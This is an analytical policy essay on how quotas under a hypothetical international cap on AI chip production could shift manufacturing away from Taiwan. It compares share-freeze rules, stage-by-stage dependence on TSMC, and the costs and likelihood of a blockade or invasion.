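# Using quota allocation to diversify AI chip production away from Taiwan

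## Background: caps on AI chip production and why current shares favour Taiwan

AI chips (also called AI accelerators), such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, are processors built to train and run AI models in data centres. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force, so a blockade or an invasion could stop most of the world's advanced AI chip production at once.

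Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year. Under such a production cap, each producer would have a quota, which is the part of the total it may make. If quotas matched producers' present shares of output, most production would stay in Taiwan. Negotiators could instead give more quota to other places, accepting some extra cost for a supply that is harder to cut off.

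### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China all design AI chips, but most designers own no factories, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The American designers use TSMC.

TSMC then makes the processor in a fab, a factory that builds circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Workers cut each finished wafer into individual chips called dies, and the fraction of dies that work is the yield. The finest circuit patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Chipmakers label their manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,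 2025) reports that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and that probably only two or three fabs can run it. TSMC has most of its fabs in Taiwan and is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

The processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory grew from about half of an AI chip's component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

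The memory companies ship their stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one finished chip. TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon layer with short, dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections in the same space. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield.

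In the last step, contract manufacturers, including the Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, mount the packaged chips on boards and build them into servers and racks at plants in several countries. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Several months of output are therefore always in production, and a blockade would trap whatever part of it was still in Taiwan.

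Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Its Ascend series made up roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, according to Epoch AI. China would therefore enter any quota negotiation as a chip producer as well as a possible attacker of Taiwan.

Dividing production by location requires distinguishing between these steps, because one chip can pass through several countries. A die made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan is as exposed to a blockade of Taiwan as one made and packaged there. TSMC's share of the world's advanced fabrication, about 90%, is also an imprecise measure of reliance on Taiwan, because it includes the company's fabs abroad and doesn't account for where chips are packaged.

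The steps also differ in how much they depend on AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the wafers made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes. (Its components explorer gives a lower figure for packaging, 80–85%, after TSMC expanded.) Most of the other wafers became chips for phones, computers and networking equipment. A fab without AI quota could therefore seek other customers, while a CoWoS or high-bandwidth memory line would have far fewer available.

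### What a production cap is for

The five largest AI chip designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, and the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled roughly every nine months since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. People who expect AI to become uncontrollable at some level of capability want to slow this growth. Limiting chip production is an attractive way to do so because chips are physical goods made in a small number of factories.

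The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contains the clearest cap clause. The agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than some leading models of 2025 used. They would also move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the fabrication of memory and processors through testing, packaging and assembly, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

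Under paragraph 7 of Article VI, an Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus, so either could block a cap or hold out for a different number. Taiwan would have no seat. Scher and colleagues hope it would declare itself bound by the agreement, as it has with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which it is not a party.

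Inspectors already track every chip, but the drafters also allow for a cap on the number of chips to guard against breakout. They use the word to mean a party's attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Such an attempt could begin with a rapid build-up of AI chips after a state left or broke the agreement, and from here on "breakout" means that build-up. Inspection stops working if a state expels the inspectors, and the state keeps the chips and fabs on its territory. The more it has of both, the sooner it could train a forbidden system. A cap limits the stock of chips and removes much of the reason to build spare fabs. The draft relies mainly on monitoring and lets the council decide whether to impose a cap.

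Scher and colleagues give no number for the cap, but its stated purpose implies a rough size. Suppose the world had 20 million AI chips in use, each lasted five years, and the council let the stock grow by 5% a year. The cap would then be 5 million chips a year, made up of 4 million replacements and 1 million additional chips. The lifetime and growth rate are invented for illustration, but under any similar assumptions output would grow by only a few per cent a year, far less than the doubling the industry is used to.

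The clause also does not specify whether the council would count chips or computing power. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the same number of chips would provide about ten times as much computing power after five years. The draft's restrictions on research into better chips would slow this growth. The unit would also affect how much quota each place received, since a place that makes older models has a larger share of the chips than of the computing power.

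Others have proposed caps for related reasons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would use one to reduce the hardware available for unmonitored training and give regulators time to catch up. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a moratorium, in effect a cap of zero. A moratorium is attractive because rival states can easily check that large, fragile and expensive fabs have stopped making advanced chips, whereas checking what existing chips are computing is much harder. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, guessed without a model that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power could by themselves provide 15 to 30 years of delay in many cases.

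Another commenter in the same discussion made the main argument against relying on hardware limits, which is that researchers might find a training method so efficient that modest hardware is enough. Koopmanschap and Barten also allow that dangerous capabilities may need less computing power over time. A cap below current output would also worsen the chip shortage from the first year. Buyers already want more chips than they can get, and in May the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, reported that chip production was replacing electricity as the tightest limit on new AI computing.

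### No cap is in force, and no proposal divides one by place

As of December 2026 no government or international body caps the world's production of AI chips, and none seems close to doing so, so any account of how a cap would work describes a hypothetical treaty. President Trump rejected a slowdown of AI development in September, and the executive who had proposed it conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). An earlier round of talks between Trump and Xi Jinping on AI safeguards ended with nothing signed (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two leaders did agree in November on a separate issue, human control over major military decisions (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

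The proposals give little detail about who would make the permitted chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two, those of Scher and colleagues and of Al Ramiah and colleagues. Scher and colleagues would limit the world total without dividing it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have countries or blocs, such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, give quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement. Governments could adjust the quotas for several reasons, including geopolitical stability, but the proposal has no rule for setting each country's or bloc's initial share of the total.

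According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the AI Futures Project's plan would give middle powers a share of computing power for joining. This determines who holds the chips, but even a large share could consist entirely of chips made in Taiwan. No published proposal seems to divide a production cap by location.

### What a share freeze does

Without a rule, negotiators are likely to start from existing output. A share freeze gives each producer or place the same share of the cap that it had of production in a chosen base year:

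quota = base-year share × production cap

Allocating quotas by each country's share of production in a base year requires only production records and avoids arguments about who deserves more. If the cap is 100 units and Taiwan made 90% of AI chips in the base year, Taiwan gets 90 units and the rest of the world gets 10. If the cap later rises to 120, Taiwan gets 108 and the others 12, so 18 of the 20 extra units go to Taiwan. A country that made no AI chips in the base year gets no quota, however good its fabs have become since.

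Without a cap, Taiwan's share can fall even if its output holds steady, because new fabs in Arizona or Japan can win orders in a growing market. For example, if Taiwan stayed at 90 units while the rest of the world grew from 10 to 60, Taiwan's share would fall from 90% to 60%. This shift is not guaranteed, because TSMC can also expand in Taiwan, but a freeze would make it impossible. The table compares these cases using invented numbers.

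| Case | Taiwan | Elsewhere | Taiwan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| No cap, new fabs open elsewhere | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Share freeze, cap of 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Share freeze, cap of 120 | 108 | 12 | 90% |
| Quota moved on purpose, cap of 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Fabs that companies had begun to build outside Taiwan before the agreement would open with no AI quota under the freeze, although their owners had planned them for a growing market. They could make phone chips instead, but they would gain no experience making AI chips, and nobody would have much reason to build packaging lines next to them.

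The effect of freezing current shares also depends on whether quotas belong to places or companies. If they belong to places, Arizona is limited to its share of production in the base year. If they belong to companies, TSMC could use part of its quota in Arizona, but a new entrant would still get nothing. TSMC would then decide how much production moved, and it would have a commercial reason to fill its fabs in Taiwan first as long as they were cheaper to run.

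Moving production is harder under a cap than in an open market because the total is fixed, so Taiwan must give up every unit of quota that goes to another place. In the last row of the table, it gives up 30 units.

In that transfer, the aim of making the permitted chips as cheaply as possible, which favours the places with the most experience and scale, conflicts with the aim of making them where a single attack cannot stop most production. Suppose a chip costs 1 to make in Taiwan and 1.2 elsewhere, again an invented figure. Under the freeze, 100 chips cost 102, and an attack that shut down Taiwan would leave 10 chips a year. With 40 units of quota elsewhere, 100 chips cost 108, about 6% more, and the same attack would leave 40, provided those chips did not depend on Taiwan for packaging or any other step.

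## Measuring how much AI chip production depends on Taiwan

How many chips could still be made after an attack on Taiwan depends on how much of each production step takes place there, and published figures differ widely. Some writers put Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking at about 90%, others at about two-thirds. Most of the gap arises because they count different processes, years and products, and some report the sales of Taiwanese companies instead of production in Taiwan. None of the usual figures covers AI chips alone.

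### Where "about 90%" and "about two-thirds" come from

The best-documented version of the higher figure is 92%, from Boston Consulting Group data for 2019. According to Statista's *Global semiconductor wafer fabrication capacity by type and location*, this was Taiwan's share of logic chips (processors and similar chips, as opposed to memory) on processes below 10 nanometres. Those processes were new, and the research firm IC Insights expected them to make up only 5% of the world's chipmaking capacity that year, as EMSNow's *Wafer Capacity by Feature Size Shows Rapid Growth* reported. Only TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea had fabs that could run them. Nvidia's main data-centre processor in 2019, the V100, still used a 12-nanometre process, so the figure doesn't include it.

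By 2022 Taiwan's share of the same class of chips was 69% and South Korea's 31%, according to Semiconductor Industry Association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*. The United States had no share because the association classed Intel's newest process, Intel 7, as 10-nanometre.

TrendForce, another research firm, sets the cutoff at 16/14 nanometres, which includes fabs in the United States and China. By that definition, Taiwan had 68% of the world's capacity in 2023, the United States 12%, South Korea 11% and China 8%, Semiconductor Digest reported. Counting only processes that use extreme ultraviolet lithography raises Taiwan's share to about 80%, van Gerven notes in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*. TSMC's 5-nanometre processes use that lithography, so 80% is the better measure for AI chips.

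DIGITIMES Research used a different method and also got about two-thirds. In a table in *Taiwan and the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2023), it added up the revenue of the four Taiwanese companies among the ten largest foundries and got 65% of the market. That total covers all processes, old and new, and includes the companies' fabs abroad.

| Taiwan's share | What it measures | Year | Compiled by |
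|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Logic chips below 10 nm, by place | 2019 | Boston Consulting Group |
| 69% | Logic chips below 10 nm, by place | 2022 | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| About 80% | Capacity on extreme ultraviolet processes, by place | 2023 | TrendForce |
| 68% | Capacity at 16/14 nm and below, by place | 2023 | TrendForce |
| 65% | Foundry revenue from all processes, by owner | 2022 | DIGITIMES Research |

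TSMC's own market share is a further source of confusion. TrendForce put it at 70% of foundry revenue in 2025, as Kim (2026) reports in *TSMC Widens Market Share Gap with Samsung*. The research firm IDC expects 44% in 2026, according to Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, but for a wider market that includes companies making their own non-memory chips. Neither number describes Taiwan. To get from a company to a place, one has to multiply the company's share by the fraction of its output that comes from there, and then add what other companies make there:

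Taiwan's share = (TSMC's share × fraction of TSMC's output made in Taiwan) + other companies' share made in Taiwan

More than 90% of TSMC's total capacity is in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*, so the correction is still small, but it will grow with every fab the company opens abroad.

Taiwan's measured share also depends on how "advanced" and "leading-edge" are defined. The OECD says memory fabs account for most of the world's capacity between 6 and 22 nanometres, so including memory in the count would make Taiwan look much less important. If "leading-edge" meant only 2-nanometre products on sale, Taiwan's share would have been zero in early 2026. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought such products to market in the first quarter, ahead of TSMC.

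The 90% figure remains common in writing about AI. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) applies it to the advanced logic chips that AI requires, without citing a source. The figure may be roughly right for AI processors, but the 2019 data cannot establish that.

### Taiwan's share at each stage

An estimate of how much AI chip production depends on Taiwan has to treat each production stage separately. The evidence is good for packaging, indirect for dies and poor for server assembly.

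| Stage | Taiwan's latest share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers (extreme ultraviolet processes) | About 80% | TrendForce capacity data for 2023 |
| AI processor dies | Roughly 80–90% | Estimate from sales data and an assumed Arizona share |
| Advanced packaging of AI chips | Nearly all, apart from Chinese chips | News reports from 2026 |
| Server assembly | Unclear | Plants in several countries |

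The 80% average for leading-edge wafers understates Taiwan's share of TSMC's newest processes, since the company still makes all its 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre chips there. These two generations brought in 41% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures in 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call. TSMC expects volume production of 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in the second half of 2027 and in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). AI chip designers who move from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre processes before these overseas fabs open will therefore depend more on Taiwan for a while.

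TSMC has not published how many AI processor dies each of its fabs makes, but a rough estimate of Taiwan's share is possible. Huawei had roughly 6% of sales in 2025, which leaves at most 94% for TSMC. If Arizona made 5% of TSMC's AI dies, Taiwan's share of the world total would be about 89%. If Arizona made 15%, it would be about 80%. The Arizona percentages are assumptions, though plausible ones for a site with a single fab in production.

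Advanced packaging is more concentrated than either kind of fabrication. CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026) cites a June New York Times report that TSMC does almost all of it. This is again TSMC's share, not Taiwan's, but the two are close here because TSMC has no advanced packaging plant operating in the United States. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports that all of the dies from TSMC's Arizona fab, including those for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, were still going to Taiwan for packaging in July 2026.

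TSMC developed CoWoS packaging and began selling it in the early 2010s, but demand stayed modest until ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, according to Domino Theory's *Advanced packaging is the latest AI bottleneck*. Packaging stayed concentrated in Taiwan because TSMC had little reason to build a second base abroad before then, and it has since struggled to build fast enough at home. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, and he even welcomed Intel's rival process, EMIB-T (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)).

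TSMC began construction of an Arizona packaging plant this year and plans to open it by 2029, Nellis and Cherney reported for Reuters in April. TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said the goal is to have CoWoS and a related three-dimensional process there "before 2029", according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Both dates are for opening the plant or having the capability, and high-volume production could take longer. For example, TSMC finished the building of its second Arizona fab by July 2025, but volume production there will start about two years later. Packaging lines may be quicker to equip than fabs, but planners should not count on TSMC packaging large numbers of AI chips in the United States before 2029.

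Intel is a partial alternative to TSMC. It already packages chips for Amazon, according to AllMind AI's *AI's next bottleneck*, which summarizes CNBC's reporting. It is unclear how many AI chips Intel could take over from TSMC.

Taiwan's share is least certain for server assembly. Counting by owner would make it very large, because the main contract manufacturers are Taiwanese, but the share assembled in Taiwan may be much smaller, because some of the work already takes place in the United States. Assembly probably matters less to an allocation, since a company can move it more easily than a fab or a CoWoS line.

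### The scarcest stage limits what survives

These shares cannot simply be averaged. A finished AI chip needs every stage, so if Taiwan stopped producing, the stage with the least capacity elsewhere would limit the output of the rest of the world:

usable output = the smallest of die, memory, packaging and assembly capacity outside Taiwan

The capacity of each production step has to be measured in the same unit, such as finished chips per year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that factories outside Taiwan can make dies for 30 AI chips a year, make memory for 60, package 5, and assemble servers for 50. Without Taiwan, the world would get 5 finished chips a year, and the dies for the other 25 would have to be stored. A new fab making dies for 10 more chips would leave the total at 5, while packaging capacity for 10 more would raise it to 15. Further packaging capacity would increase output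 until it reached 30, the limit set by the supply of dies.

The calculation must also be done separately for each chip design, because packaging lines are not interchangeable. For example, Arizona might make dies for 20 chips of a design that needs CoWoS, while Intel has packaging lines for 5 chips of another design whose dies come from Taiwan. Adding up capacity across designs would suggest that 5 chips could still be made during a blockade, but none could be made until somebody redesigned a chip or converted a packaging line. C.C. Wei made a related point about foundries in July, saying that choosing a new process and bringing it to volume production takes about five years.

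The location of memory plants is also an incomplete measure of dependence on Taiwan. Most high-bandwidth memory plants are elsewhere, but each stack of the newest generation, HBM4, has a logic die at its base that could be made in Taiwan. Zeng reports that Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometre process. A memory company that bought the die from a Taiwanese fab would lose that supply in a blockade, even if its memory plants kept running.

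Taiwan's 80–90% share of AI dies therefore understates how much AI chip production now depends on Taiwan. As long as Arizona's dies go to Taiwan for packaging, losing Taiwan would stop close to 94% of world production by 2025 sales, which is nearly everything except Huawei's chips. In the earlier example, moving 40 of 100 units of quota abroad left 40 chips a year after an attack. If the recipients could package only 5 chips a year, the same transfer would leave 5, at the same extra cost.

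### Where the shares are heading without a cap

In TSMC's best-known forecast, from July 2025, Wei said that "around 30% of our 2-nanometer and more advanced capacity" will be in Arizona once the site there is complete (*Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). The forecast gives no completion date and leaves out the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, on which TSMC has much more capacity in Taiwan. At the time, the company planned six fabs and two packaging plants in Arizona. It has since added at least four more plants to the plan, for a total of 12 according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The eventual share could therefore be higher than 30% if TSMC's plans for Taiwan have not grown as fast.

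*Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports a much lower near-term forecast from Lien Hsien-ming, who heads the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei. In January 2026, Lien predicted that under 15% of TSMC's most advanced production would be in the United States by 2029. Work on the third Arizona fab had only recently started, and Lien thought TSMC would struggle to start mass production there by then. His forecast is compatible with TSMC's, which describes the site once it is finished rather than production by 2029.

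TrendForce's forecasts for the United States are higher, but they cover all companies and include older processes. According to van Gerven, TrendForce expected the American share of capacity at 16/14 nanometres and below to rise from 12% in 2023 to 17% in 2027, and Taiwan's to fall from 68% to 60%. TSMC and Samsung would own over half of the American capacity. A more recent TrendForce estimate, reported by SemiMedia, is that the United States will have about 28% of advanced capacity by 2030.

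Earlier forecasts may have overestimated how quickly chip production would move out of Taiwan. In May 2023, TrendForce predicted that Taiwan's share of 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre chips would fall from 80% to 66% by 2026 (Taipei Times, 2023). In late 2026, TSMC had one Arizona fab in production and was still installing equipment in the second.

Meanwhile, TSMC is building even more in Taiwan. In October it counted nearly 20 plants in progress worldwide, 13 of them in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. That means about 70% of the new plants will be in Taiwan, though they differ in size and some do packaging. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, had counted 16 in Taiwan in July, as ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reports.

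That proportion lowers Taiwan's overall share only slowly, because new plants join a large existing base. If TSMC had 100 units of capacity, 90 of them in Taiwan, and added 50 more with 35 in Taiwan, Taiwan's share would go from 90% to 83%. Taiwan's share of 2-nanometre capacity may not fall even this much at first. TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027 (transcript by 张), but its third Arizona fab, the first there designed for that process, will only start to receive equipment in September 2027 (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

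### How the base year changes a share freeze

A share freeze fixes each country's quota at its share of production in whichever year negotiators choose. The published figures cover advanced chips in general, not AI chips specifically, but they show roughly how much that choice matters. With a production cap of 100 units, the 2019 shares for logic below 10 nanometres would give Taiwan 92 units, and the 2022 shares would give it 69. Both would give the United States and China nothing. TrendForce's 2023 figures, which cover a broader range of processes, would give Taiwan 68, the United States 12 and China 8. Negotiators would therefore also have to choose which processes to count, and that choice can decide whether a country receives any quota.

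For AI chips, the next few years matter most. A 2026 base year would come before 3-nanometre production starts in Arizona and Japan, and before TSMC packages chips in the United States. Assuming the United States made 8% of AI dies that year, it would receive 8 units out of 100. With a 2029 base year, it might receive up to 15 if Lien's ceiling for TSMC's most advanced production also held for AI chips. If negotiators waited until the Arizona site was finished and its shares matched TSMC's forecast, the United States might receive 30.

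Arizona's quota would depend on both the year and the stage at which inspectors count a chip. If they credited a chip to the place that fabricated its processor dies, Arizona would earn quota for its 2026 output even though all those chips passed through Taiwan. If they credited it to the place that packaged it, Arizona would earn nothing for 2026 and perhaps very little for 2029. A packaging rule would better reflect dependence on Taiwan, but it would fix the count at the stage where Taiwan's lead is greatest.

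A late base year also has drawbacks. An agreement that took effect in 2027 could not use production from 2029, since the cap would already have affected it. To use a year that late, negotiators would have to delay the freeze or rely on forecasts, which have been wrong before. If they announced a future base year, every producer would have a reason to make as many AI chips as possible before it ended, and the world would enter the agreement with more chips and fabs than it otherwise would have. A past base year avoids this problem because producers cannot change their past output, but an earlier year leaves out more of the recent move away from Taiwan.

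## Estimating what a blockade or invasion would cost and what protection is worth

Making AI chips outside Taiwan adds costs every year, and it pays off only if something interrupts production on the island. How much extra cost is justified depends on how often interruptions would happen, how long they would last and how much harm the loss of chips would do. Several recent studies describe how Taiwan's fabs would stop and how this would affect the world economy. They include much less about recovery times and almost no numbers on likelihood.

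### How fabs would stop, and for how long

A fab runs day and night and needs steady electricity, very pure chemicals and gases, spare parts for machines built in several countries, and engineers who can keep those machines running. A shortage of any of these can halt production, and even a short power failure can ruin wafers already in process. A 24-minute outage in November 2024 at a fab owned by Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese foundry, may have cost $2–6 million, according to TrendForce's *Power Cut Over 20 Minutes at Vanguard’s Taoyuan Fab on November 11th* (2024). Packaging plants may be more easily disrupted than fabs. Tom's Hardware's *Blackouts in Taiwan* describes a power plant failure that briefly halted chip packagers while TSMC and other foundries kept working.

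The mildest of the political threats is a quarantine, in which China would inspect or turn back some ships bound for Taiwan and call this law enforcement. It could hurt the fabs even if chip shipments continued, because Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy and generates almost half its electricity from liquefied natural gas. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, simulated such a case with Taiwanese partners in the summer of 2025. In the simulation, described in FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), the team playing China pressed Qatar to delay gas deliveries while Chinese coast guard ships patrolled around the island. FDD estimates that cutting gas imports to almost nothing would halve the capacity of Taiwan's grid. The government would then have to choose between powering homes and hospitals and powering chip factories. The American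 team thought it could divert replacement gas within one to three days, in exchange for Taiwanese investment in the United States, so a quarantine might do the fabs little harm if allies reacted quickly.

A blockade would try to stop nearly all traffic, and it is an act of war under international law. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports on 26 war games of a blockade set in 2028, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Natural gas ran out in about 10 days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal lasted 7 weeks and oil 20. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes a case in which nothing reached the island. In week nine, when coal was gone, electricity production fell to 20% of normal, only enough for emergency services. All manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at that level (Defense News, *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game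 warns*, 2025).

The fabs might lose power earlier, since a government that expected a long blockade would ration electricity from the start. Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On* is more hopeful, projecting that in 2027 fuel reserves and renewable energy could cover about a third of a normal year's electricity use. But this depends on cutting demand by 70%, which would probably include cuts to the fabs. Getting finished chips out may be easier than getting fuel in, because chips are light and valuable, like the goods blockade runners have historically preferred, while coal and gas need large ships.

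The length of a blockade depended heavily on US involvement. When the United States stayed out, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships bound for Taiwan. In one wargame where American and Taiwanese warships escorted convoys, Taiwan's electricity fell to 35% of its peacetime level but recovered within the 20 weeks played. The two countries lost more than a hundred merchant ships.

Undamaged fabs could begin to recover once a blockade ended. Bloomberg Economics, in an analysis republished by Insurance Journal (2026), expects that fabs idled by a lack of supplies could need months to resume exports. If the wafers in process were ruined, customers would then wait about four more months for the first new AI chips, because production takes that long.

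An invasion could stop the fabs in several ways at once. Bloomberg Economics expects missile strikes close to industrial areas, cyberattacks or cut cables that interrupt utilities, a blockade, and engineers unwilling to work under siege. Lu Tsaiying of DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, told Resilience Media that electrical substations would be the easiest targets. If the fabs were destroyed, the outage would last years. Cancian's report suggests that building comparable fabs elsewhere could take a decade. That may be too pessimistic for a single fab, since TSMC is taking about two years to equip its second Arizona fab, but after a war many fabs would need the same scarce machines at once.

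China might also capture the fabs intact or gain control of them through a settlement. Bloomberg Economics notes that Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan in that case. Production would then either recover for China alone or stall because the fabs could no longer buy foreign equipment.

Earthquakes are the only threat considered here that has already hit the fabs. After a magnitude-7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC said more than 70% of its chipmaking tools were working again within ten hours. A stronger earthquake nearer the fabs could do far more damage, but the ports would probably reopen soon, foreign engineers could fly in, and nobody would try to stop the repairs.

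### What the economic estimates include

The best-known estimates express the damage as lost world output in the first year. Cancian's report summarizes the older ones.

| Scenario | Loss in the first year | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade without lethal force | $2 trillion, about 2% of world output | Rhodium Group, 2022 |
| Blockade, with US sanctions in response | $5 trillion, about 4% | Bloomberg, 2024 |
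| Blockade lasting a year | 5.3% | Bloomberg Economics, 2026 |
| War between the US and China | $10.6 trillion, 9.6% | Bloomberg Economics, 2026 |

Rhodium's researchers describe their figure as a minimum. At the high end, Cancian's report extrapolates from a 2016 RAND study to a loss of as much as 15% in a long and severe war.

In the 2026 analysis, the loss of Taiwan removes 62% of the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. Bloomberg Economics assumes that industries that use chips shrink by about as much as their chip supply does. A blockade therefore cuts production of smartphones and similar electronics by 60%, and of cars and home electronics by 30%. The economists also add a shock to financial markets and 50% tariffs between the United States and China. They assume the blockade lasts a full year to make the scenarios comparable, although they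 think it would end much sooner. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the loss in the war scenario would exceed 15%.

None of these totals measures the benefit of moving AI chip quota, because much of the damage comes from the collapse of trade and the loss of chips for phones, cars and machinery. Even if 40% of AI chips were made in Arizona and Japan, a war would still end trade between the United States and China.

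The war scenario is relevant to quota allocation because it cuts production of advanced electronics outside China by 75%, compared with 60% in a blockade. The additional loss occurs because disrupted shipping and the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging also hold back factories elsewhere. A war would therefore eliminate roughly a third of the advanced production that survives a blockade. Factories near the fighting would suffer most. South Korea, home to two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, loses 23% of its output in this scenario and Japan 14.7%, compared with 6.6% for the United States.

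### How likely an attack is

Most analysts describe the likelihood of a blockade or invasion in words. Bloomberg Economics considers both an invasion and a total blockade improbable for now, though it thinks the risk of conflict is rising. It considers a further increase in tension, such as an accidental clash at sea, the most likely of its five scenarios for the next five years. US Senator Tammy Duckworth thinks China is more likely to try an economic blockade than an invasion in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026).

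In the best-known survey, from CSIS in 2024, 89% of 35 Taiwanese experts and 64% of 52 American experts thought China was likely or very likely to use a blockade if it sought to force unification within five years. These percentages are easy to misread because they cover only which method China would choose after deciding to use force, not how likely it is to make that decision.

China has strong reasons not to attack Taiwan. In a major war it could lose more than half of its active ground forces, including 100,000 soldiers killed, according to a Taipei Times (2026) report on *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the Taiwan Strait (IANS, *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked*, 2026). These risks to its army and trade make an attack less likely but don't rule it out, since leaders can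 misjudge the risks or decide to accept them.

Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, argued at the CSIS launch that analysts spend too much effort estimating how likely each event is, because the likelihood depends on circumstances at the time. But negotiators cannot divide quota without implying some view of the risk. A share freeze, for example, implies that the risk is too small to justify paying for protection. Negotiators would do better to state a range of probabilities openly and see which decisions change within it.

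### A break-even test

To compare the risk with the loss from moving production, let f be the fraction of time that Taiwan's output is unavailable, d the fraction of output lost by producing elsewhere, and k the value of a chip in a crisis relative to its value in normal times.

A unit of quota in Taiwan produces one chip in normal times and none in a crisis, so its average value is 1 − f. The same unit elsewhere produces 1 − d chips at all times. Each is worth 1 in normal times and k in a crisis, for an average value of (1 − d)(1 − f + fk). Moving the unit pays if

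(1 − d)(1 − f + fk) > 1 − f

which is the same as

d < fk / (1 − f + fk)

Suppose f is 6%. If chips are worth no more in a crisis than at other times (k = 1), moving production is worthwhile only if the loss of output is below 6%. If chips are worth five times as much in a crisis (k = 5), the limit rises to about 24%. The table gives the highest acceptable loss for other values.

| Taiwan's output unavailable (f) | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
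|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 2% of the time | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| 6% of the time | 6% | 24% | 39% |

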